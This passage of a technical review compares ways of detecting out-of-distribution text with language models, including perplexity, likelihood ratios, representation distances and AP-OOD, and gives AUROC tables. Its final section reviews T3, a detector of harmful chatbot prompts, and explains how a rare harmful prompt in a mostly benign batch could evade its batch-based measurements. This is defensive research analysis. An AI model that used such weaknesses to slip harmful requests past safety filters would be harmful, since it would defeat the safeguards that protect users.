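The printed formula for S also multiplies probabilities over the whole text without correcting for length, so the logarithm of S is minus the gain per token times the number of tokens. Suppose fine-tuning improves the prediction of a 400-token newsgroup post and a 25-token film-review sentence by the same 0.3 bits per token. The total gains are 120 and 7.5 bits, so the detector separates the two texts even though fine-tuning helped equally per token. If Zhang and colleagues used the formula as printed, length could therefore produce both the near-zero AUROC of likelihood on SST-2 and the perfect AUROC of the ratio.

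The test against IMDB reviews is better evidence, because those reviews are paragraphs. Their total likelihood was usually lower than the newsgroup posts', so they can't have been much shorter overall unless their wording was also much harder to predict. The ratio still had an AUROC of 100.0%.

For the bank, using the total gain would cause the opposite problem. A banking request of 20 tokens with a gain of 1.5 bits per token has a total gain of 30 bits, while a pasted recipe of 200 tokens with a gain of 0.2 bits per token has a total of 40. The recipe would therefore look more familiar than the request, and dividing by length corrects this.

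Averaging over tokens seems to conflict with Neyman and Pearson's theorem, which is about the total ratio. With the true probabilities, a longer text provides more evidence and the total is the right score. A recipe would then fit the OOD model better than the ID model at almost every token, and each line would add evidence that it is OOD. But the base model only approximates the OOD model. Fine-tuning on chat messages may slightly improve predictions for recipes too, in which case each additional token counts in favour of accepting them. Averaging loses some real evidence but keeps this small error from accumulating. Given Moore and Lewis's result, the average is the safer choice for messages of varying length.

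### Misspelled spam

Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal on SMS spam to their assumption that OOD text is ordinary language, which spam violates because its senders misspell words on purpose to get past filters. A message such as "cl4im ur pr1ze n0w" is hard for both models to predict, and the ratio cancels this shared difficulty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fine-tuning lowers the surprise of an ordinary text message from 5.0 to 3.5 bits per token. It also lowers the surprise of the spam, from 9.0 to 8.0, because the fine-tuned model has learned the abbreviations people use in text messages. Fine-tuned perplexity then separates the two messages by 4.5 bits per token, but the ratio separates them by only 0.5, the difference between drops of 1.5 and 1.0.

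They give a similar explanation for why the ratio does slightly worse than likelihood on SpamAssassin, where the emails contain header lines and other structured data.

Length may also contribute to the SMS result. If the spam messages are longer than the ordinary ones, their total probability is lower, which makes likelihood look better than it is. Their total gain may also be higher, which would make the ratio look worse. Zhang and colleagues don't report per-token scores, which would show how much of the reversal remains after correcting for length.

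Fine-tuning the second model as well, on examples of spam, raised the AUROC on SMS spam from 86.6% to 100.0%, as one would expect from a better estimate of the OOD probabilities. The bank can do this for a known kind of unwanted message, but not for questions it hasn't anticipated.

A bank could use both scores and flag a message if its perplexity is too high or its gain is too low. If each threshold causes false alarms on 2.5% of requests, the two together cause them on at most 5%. The gain would catch fluent recipes and perplexity would catch gibberish, but each threshold would have to be looser than if its score were used alone. Zhang and colleagues don't test this combination.

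### Questions and their answers

The ratio did badly in some of Zhang and colleagues' tests on question answering. They took versions of Llama 2 that other developers had fine-tuned for mathematics, law or medicine and tried to recognise questions from outside each subject. They computed the ratio for the question, for the model's answer, and for the answer given the question. The questions in SQuAD 2.0 are about encyclopedia passages, and those in PIQA are about everyday physical tasks. The table gives AUROC in percent.

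| ID questions | OOD questions | Question | Answer | Answer given question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | SQuAD 2.0 | 11.2 | 54.6 | 68.8 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | PIQA | 97.6 | 96.1 | 99.4 |
| Law (CaseHOLD) | SQuAD 2.0 | 24.6 | 90.8 | 39.2 |
| Law (CaseHOLD) | PIQA | 92.4 | 99.2 | 0.5 |
| Medicine (PubMedQA) | SQuAD 2.0 | 90.2 | 79.4 | 57.6 |
| Medicine (PubMedQA) | PIQA | 100.0 | 86.1 | 24.7 |

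Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor question-only scores to questions being short and uninformative. That would explain an AUROC near 50%, but not one of 11%, which means the score separates the questions quite well but in the wrong direction. The fine-tuning is a more likely cause, because developers of question-answering models often compute the training loss only on the answers. The model then doesn't learn to predict the questions, and changes to its weights may even make them harder to predict. If the surprise of every question rises by 0.2 bits per token, the log-probability of a 60-token mathematics problem falls by 12 bits and that of a 12-token SQuAD question by only 2.4, so the summed ratio marks the mathematics problem as less familiar. This is a guess about how the developers trained these models, and it doesn't explain the good results on PIQA.

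Zhang and colleagues score answers because a specialised model often responds strangely to questions outside its subject. When they asked the mathematics model whether the United States has nuclear power plants, it calculated the percentage of states that have them. They recommend the answer score as consistently the best, but their results don't support this. The score for the answer given the question works better for mathematics, and the score for the question alone works better for medicine. Against the same PIQA questions, the score for the answer given the question is nearly perfect with the mathematics model but almost completely reversed with the law model.

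The bank can avoid much of this trouble by fine-tuning on the customers' requests and computing the loss on every token of each request. A chat model fine-tuned only to write good replies isn't a suitable model of what customers type.

### The ratio and training from scratch

On CLINC150, Zhang and colleagues' ratio and the small GPT-2 that Wu and colleagues trained from scratch both have an AUROC of 91.7%, but the ratio uses two versions of a model with more than 50 times as many parameters. Both beat the fine-tuned GPT-2's perplexity, which has an AUROC of 89.8%. On ROSTD, the ratio's AUROC of 99.4% is slightly above the from-scratch model's 99.1%.

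These comparisons are between papers, whose data splits may differ. Zhang and colleagues reran several earlier methods with their own splits because the original set-ups were inconsistent. In their rerun, Gangal and colleagues' method reached 98.1% on ROSTD without labels, while the original paper's best result without labels was 96.4%. That 1.7-point difference is larger than most of the differences at issue here. Llama 2 may also have trained on CLINC150's ID queries, which would reduce their gain. There is no reason, from these figures, to think that either approach is clearly better on CLINC150.

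A developer could also combine the two approaches by using a from-scratch model of the requests and a base model as the second model. This might reduce the false alarms that new names cause. In the earlier example, an unseen shop name raised the from-scratch model's mean surprise from 4.00 to 4.55 bits. Suppose the base model's surprise is 5 bits on an ordinary token and 12 on the name. Its mean then rises from 5.00 to 5.35 bits, so the difference between the two means changes by 0.20 bits, compared with 0.55 for the from-scratch model alone. Moore and Lewis advise using comparable models, which here would mean a base model of modest size with the same tokenizer. None of the papers discussed here tests this pairing.

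### The missing denominator in AI-text detection

Detectors of machine-written text make a similar omission. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (Smirnov, 2026) starts from the best test for that task, which divides the probability of a text under an AI source by its probability under a human source. A detector that flags low perplexity replaces the AI source with a general language model and leaves out the human source. It therefore flags polished human writing, which is easy to predict. The bank's perplexity detector instead lacks a model of OOD text, but both scores depend too much on how predictable the text is in general.

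Smirnov restored the denominator step by step, starting with an estimate computed from the scoring model itself. Plain perplexity scored formal student essays as more machine-like than informal human writing in about 78% of pairs. Fully restoring the denominator reduced this to 51%, which is close to chance. The bias against formal writing shrank with each step for three sizes of GPT-2.

Smirnov also fine-tuned GPT-2 on a broad collection of human text and used the resulting model as the denominator. The AUROC rose from 83.8% to 99.2% for telling machine text from *New York Times* journalism, and from 80.5% to 90.7% for the student essays. These figures use the weight on the denominator that worked best, which a developer would have to find without knowing which texts were machine-written.

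The correction removes the extra false flags on formal prose, but other false flags remain. Smirnov also found that scores with the denominator restored were worse at recognising text from AI systems that the detector had not been built for. Text from many AI systems has low perplexity, so a detector that relies less on perplexity is somewhat worse at recognising text from new systems.

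## Pre-training and detectors that measure representation distance

Perplexity and the likelihood ratio both depend on the probabilities that models give to a text's tokens. A detector can instead use a language model's internal vectors, flagging a text whose vector lies far from those of the ID texts. Broad pre-training can help this kind of detector, even though it hurts a perplexity detector by making OOD texts such as recipes easy to predict. To predict the next word of a recipe, a model has to use the fact that the text is about cooking, so its vectors for recipes tend to resemble one another and differ from its vectors for banking requests. A recipe can therefore have low perplexity and still lie far from every request. Training a model from scratch on banking requests doesn't teach it to separate recipes from those requests.

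### Two distances in two dimensions

The developer first runs the ID texts through the model and stores one vector per text, often the average of its token vectors. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but suppose these have two. The bank has two requests about cards, at (4, 1) and (4, −1), and two about transfers, at (−4, 1) and (−4, −1). Their mean is (0, 0), and their standard deviation is 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second.

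Mahalanobis distance measures how far a vector z lies from the mean μ relative to the spread of the ID vectors in that direction:

$$d_M(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)}$$

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the ID vectors vary along each axis and how the axes vary together. In the example, the axes vary independently, so the squared distance is (z₁/4)² + (z₂/1)².

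Nearest-neighbour distance ignores the mean and measures the straight-line distance from z to the k-th closest ID vector. The table uses k = 1.

| New text | Position | Straight-line distance to mean | Mahalanobis distance | Distance to nearest request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Card request | (4, 0) | 4 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Recipe | (0, 3) | 3 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Library-card question | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 4.1 |

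The straight-line distance to the mean ranks the recipe as more familiar than the card request. Mahalanobis distance corrects this ranking because requests rarely vary along the second axis. But it does not flag the question about transferring a library card, which lies exactly between the two groups of requests, where the bank has no requests. Nearest-neighbour distance flags this question. A developer with labelled requests could also compute a separate mean for each class and use the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest mean.

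Either distance can replace perplexity in the detector, with a threshold set on held-out requests as before.

### Detection without fine-tuning

In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) measured both distances in RoBERTa without changing its weights. They used the ID texts only to compute the means and covariance and to find the neighbours. They then fine-tuned the model for ten epochs to predict the ID texts' class labels and measured the distances again. The table gives AUROC in percent for six of their nine dataset pairs.

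| ID text | OOD text | Un-tuned, Mahalanobis | Un-tuned, neighbour | Fine-tuned, Mahalanobis | Fine-tuned, neighbour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 Newsgroups | SST-2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.1 | 97.3 |
| 20 Newsgroups | RTE | 100.0 | 100.0 | 94.5 | 92.2 |
| 20 Newsgroups | CLINC150 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 96.4 | 95.3 |
| 20 Newsgroups | IMDB | 99.0 | 98.8 | 96.1 | 95.1 |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 99.6 | 96.7 | 89.3 | 86.5 |
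| News, some classes | News, other classes | 55.0 | 81.6 | 87.7 | 92.5 |

The un-tuned model detected OOD text almost perfectly whenever the text came from another dataset, and fine-tuning made detection worse. When the OOD text came from other classes of the same news collection, the un-tuned model's Mahalanobis distance was barely better than chance, and fine-tuning helped a lot.

Angles between the vectors help explain both results. Before fine-tuning, the mean vectors of the newsgroup classes were only 1.5 degrees apart on average, so the whole dataset occupied one narrow region and text from other sources fell outside it. After one epoch they were 91 degrees apart, and the average angle between a post and the mean of its class had grown from 4.3 to 19.6 degrees. Uppaal and colleagues argue that OOD texts then fall between the class regions. With one fine-tuning method, more training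 lowered the AUROC for RTE further, from 95.5% after one epoch to 91.9% after ten.

A pre-trained model places news stories from an unfamiliar class in the same narrow region of its representation space as the in-distribution (ID) stories, so the two are hard to tell apart by distance until fine-tuning separates the classes.

The datasets differ in more than subject, so the perfect scores should be treated with some caution. Newsgroup posts are often long, while SST-2 and CLINC150 consist of single sentences. IMDB and SST-2 are both film reviews, so the un-tuned model's score of 99.6% can't be explained by subject and must have come from length, style or formatting. In the bank example, the solicitor's letter would probably lie far from the other requests, but a short medical question in ordinary chat style would be a harder test than any of the pairs from different datasets.

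The gain over perplexity also depends on the pair of distributions. Using perplexity, Arora and colleagues' fine-tuned GPT-2 reached 96.9% on IMDB against SST-2, about the same as nearest-neighbour distance with the un-tuned model. On new classes from the same news collection, though with a different split, perplexity reached only 60.2%. The fine-tuned RoBERTa did far better, at 92.5%, but it was trained with class labels.

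### When fine-tuning helps

Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, found that fine-tuning helped detectors recognise semantic shifts but hurt them on other shifts. The results for 20 Newsgroups seem to contradict this, because fine-tuning hurt detection on those pairs, which Uppaal and colleagues also label semantic shifts.

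The disagreement is mostly about terminology. Film reviews differ from newsgroup posts in class, genre, style and length, and a model that hasn't been fine-tuned can use all of these differences. In the news test, only the classes change. Fine-tuning on class labels trains the model to represent what separates the classes and discard the rest, which helps in the news test but removes useful information in the others.

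A bank that wants to detect both kinds of shift could use an un-tuned model to detect text from other sources and its fine-tuned classifier to detect new kinds of request. One frozen model can't easily do both jobs. When Uppaal and colleagues trained only a classification layer on top of RoBERTa's frozen weights, accuracy reached 61% after 100 epochs, while fine-tuning the whole model reached 86% after ten.

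"Fine-tuning" here also differs from the next-token training behind a perplexity score. All three methods that Uppaal and colleagues tried trained on the labels. One first trained for three epochs on masked-word prediction on the ID text, but because it then trained on the labels too, its results don't show how next-token training alone would change the distances.

### Summaries and translations

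Ren and colleagues measured distance in models that write text. They averaged the vectors of all the tokens in the incoming article, or in the summary the model wrote, and computed a Mahalanobis distance for each. They also computed a relative distance, which subtracts the article's distance from a broad collection of web text:

$$d_{\text{rel}}(z) = d_M^2(z;\,\mu_{\text{ID}}, \Sigma_{\text{ID}}) - d_M^2(z;\,\mu_{\text{web}}, \Sigma_{\text{web}})$$

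Like the likelihood ratio, it cancels much of the effect of an article being unusual by any standard. A high value means the article fits general web text better than it fits the ID articles. The table gives AUROC in percent for PEGASUS fine-tuned on BBC articles.

| OOD text | Perplexity of summary | Distance of article | Relative distance of article | Distance of summary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
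| CNN and Daily Mail | 42.4 | 65.1 | 82.8 | 94.4 |
| Other news publications | 66.5 | 79.9 | 93.0 | 93.3 |
| Reddit stories | 90.9 | 97.4 | 99.8 | 98.5 |
| Casual dialogues (SAMSum) | 85.1 | 99.5 | 99.9 | 98.5 |

Every distance beats perplexity in every row. The largest gain is on CNN and the Daily Mail, partly because of a common failure in which the model summarised a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted". A stock phrase like that can be easy to predict yet very unlike a real summary of a BBC article.

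Ren and colleagues also found that perplexity predicted summary quality reasonably well when the article resembled the training data, but unreliably for OOD articles. Combining perplexity with a distance score worked better for deciding which summaries to show.

Perplexity did even worse with their English–French translation model, which apparently had no pre-training. This would suggest that training from scratch doesn't help, but a later repeat casts doubt on that. In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) trained the same type of translation model on the same data and tested it on the same OOD sources. The table compares the AUROCs from 2022 and 2026.

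| OOD text | Perplexity, 2022 | Perplexity, 2026 | Distance of source text, 2022 | Distance of source text, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IT | 34.3 | 91.3 | 82.8 | 93.3 |
| Subtitles | 35.9 | 91.3 | 90.0 | 87.3 |
| Medical | 36.3 | 73.1 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
| Law | 39.2 | 45.1 | 51.1 | 60.5 |
| Koran | 65.7 | 71.8 | 73.7 | 74.5 |

The distances differ by at most about 10 points between the two runs, but perplexity on IT texts differs by 57. The 2022 model trained for 2 million steps and the 2026 model for 100,000, with different optimisers, and the search method used to generate translations may also have differed. Any of these differences could change how confident a model is in its own translations.

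The reversed rankings for IT and medical texts therefore support the claim that perplexity can fail without pre-training less strongly than they seemed to. Only the legal texts stayed below 50% in both runs. Ren and colleagues found that the legal texts shared more single words with the training data than any other test set did.

The two papers also don't settle whether fine-tuning or training from scratch gives the better perplexity score. On their shared datasets, perplexity averaged 71% for the summariser and 46% for the translator in 2022, but 64% and 72% in 2026. The two models also perform different tasks. Hofmann and colleagues point out that a translation has to follow its source closely, so high surprise suggests a problem, whereas an article has many good summaries, so even a familiar article can lead to uncertain word choices.

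### What averaging the tokens hides

The detector in *AP-OOD* averages a text's token vectors with unequal weights. Hofmann and colleagues use a small example to show the problem with equal weights. Each ID text has two tokens, one near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1). Each OOD text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). The equal-weight average is about (0, 0) for both kinds of text, so no distance between averages can separate them.

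AP-OOD learns a set of directions w₁ to w_M from the ID texts. For each direction, it computes a weighted average in which tokens that point the same way count for more. It then compares the result with the same weighted average over all ID tokens. With the token vectors of a text as the columns of Z and those of all ID texts as the columns of Z̃, the squared distance is

$$d^2(Z) = \sum_{j=1}^{M}\Big(w_j^\top Z\,\mathrm{softmax}(\beta Z^\top w_j) - w_j^\top \tilde Z\,\mathrm{softmax}(\beta \tilde Z^\top w_j)\Big)^2$$

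The softmax turns each token's dot product with the direction into a weight. The weights add up to 1, and β controls how unequal they are. For the direction w = (1, 1) and β = 1, the ID tokens have dot products of 2 and −2, so their weights are about 0.98 and 0.02 and their weighted average is 1.93. The weighted average over all ID tokens is also 1.93, so the distance is zero. Both OOD tokens have a dot product of 0, so their weighted average is 0 and the squared distance is about 3.7.

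With β = 0, all tokens count equally, and with enough directions the formula becomes the ordinary Mahalanobis distance. Comparing β = 0 with other values therefore tests the effect of unequal weights. On the summarisation task, AP-OOD applied to the input articles had a mean AUROC of 84.1% with β = 0 and 99.0% with β = 0.25, compared with 88.4% for ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

In the tests without OOD training data, Hofmann and colleagues still chose β and the number of directions by checking how well the method detected a separate set of outliers. A bank would need its own outliers to do the same, and the results might be worse if those outliers were unlike the texts its customers later send.

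Measuring distance adds little computation. For 32 texts of 512 tokens, PEGASUS took 28 milliseconds to compute the vectors and 35 seconds to write the summaries. Mahalanobis distance added 0.5 milliseconds, and AP-OOD added 6.6 milliseconds. A detector that measures the incoming text can therefore reject it before the model writes a summary, while one that uses the perplexity of the output can reject it only afterward.

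### The Pile as in-distribution text

The most direct recent comparison of perplexity and representation distance uses Pythia with 160 million parameters, slightly more than the smallest GPT-2. The ID text is the Pile, Pythia's training corpus, so Pythia counts as a from-scratch model, though its ID text is extremely broad. Hofmann and colleagues tested it on five OOD sources and scored the input text itself. The table gives AUROC in percent.

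| OOD text | Perplexity | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour | AP-OOD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4chan posts | 65.1 | 35.3 | 39.3 | 88.0 |
| Company annual reports | 48.3 | 54.7 | 59.4 | 68.1 |
| Articles on long COVID | 89.5 | 75.5 | 70.6 | 91.8 |
| Hospital records | 85.9 | 75.7 | 75.6 | 86.4 |
| Twitter posts | 99.2 | 97.9 | 81.5 | 99.1 |
| Mean | 77.6 | 67.8 | 65.3 | 86.7 |

Perplexity detects tweets almost perfectly but can't tell annual reports from the Pile. Annual reports are formal, repetitive English, and a model trained on a huge variety of documents predicts them about as well as it predicts ID text. Wu and colleagues' from-scratch GPT-2, of similar size, had an AUROC of 99.1% on ROSTD, where the ID text covered only three subjects. The test sets differ too much for an exact comparison, but starting from random weights clearly doesn't prevent general fluency from weakening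 a detector when the ID text is as broad as a pre-training corpus.

Distance doesn't always beat perplexity. Mahalanobis distance does worse than perplexity here on four of the five sources, and it ranks most 4chan posts as more familiar than text from the Pile. A single Gaussian probably describes a corpus of encyclopedia articles, preprints and code poorly, because its mean lies somewhere among these groups and its spread is large in many directions. But nearest-neighbour distance, which doesn't assume a single group, does no better on average, so averaging the token vectors may also be a problem.

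AP-OOD has the best mean, but almost all of its 9-point lead over perplexity comes from the 4chan posts and the annual reports. Its advantage also shrinks at a practical threshold, where each detector accepts 95% of the ID text. AP-OOD then wrongly accepts 56% of the OOD texts on average, and perplexity accepts 59%. AP-OOD ranks the 4chan posts well overall, but at this threshold it wrongly accepts 88% of them, compared with 73% for perplexity.

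### Safe prompts as in-distribution text

A detector can also treat harmless requests to a chatbot as in-distribution text and flag anything far from them as possibly unsafe. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) collected about 40,000 such requests and tested detectors on hateful messages and on attempts to make a chatbot help with something harmful. They didn't include perplexity as a baseline.

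Plain distances were poor at detecting harmful text. Nearest-neighbour distance had AUROCs between 77% and 84% on six collections of hateful or toxic text, and Mahalanobis distance between 62% and 73%. On AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, their AUROCs fell to 42% and 27%, so harmful instructions tended to lie closer to the safe prompts than other safe prompts did. Perplexity also produces reversed rankings like this. The reversal on AdvBench probably occurs because a request for something dangerous can use the same plain wording as a request for a cake recipe.

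*Trust The Typical* describes T3, a method that uses vectors from three models and takes four measurements with each. Two test whether a new prompt falls close to safe reference prompts, given how tightly those prompts are packed. The other two use a ball around the new prompt, just large enough to contain its nearest neighbours among the other prompts being tested, and check for safe reference prompts inside it. T3 then learns which combinations of the 12 numbers are normal for safe prompts.

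T3 was much better than plain distance on most sets. For instance, its two versions reached 96% and 97% on AdvBench. They reached only 58% and 68% on XSTest, a set of prompts that was also hard for plain distance.

T3's best results depend heavily on the measurements that use other test prompts. Ganguly and colleagues report that, across four comparisons, T3 with all four measurements wrongly flagged between 0.1% and 1.6% of safe prompts while catching 95% of harmful ones. With only the two measurements that use the reference prompts, it wrongly flagged between 21% and 35% of safe prompts.

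The other two measurements require a batch of prompts, so a system that judges each message on its own can't take them. They may also work less well on ordinary traffic, where harmful prompts are rare. If a batch contains many harmful prompts, the nearest neighbours of a harmful prompt are likely to be harmful too, so its ball is small and contains no safe reference prompts. If only one prompt in 100 is harmful, many of its neighbours may be safe, and its ball may be large enough to include safe reference prompts. The harmful prompt would then look normal on both measurements.
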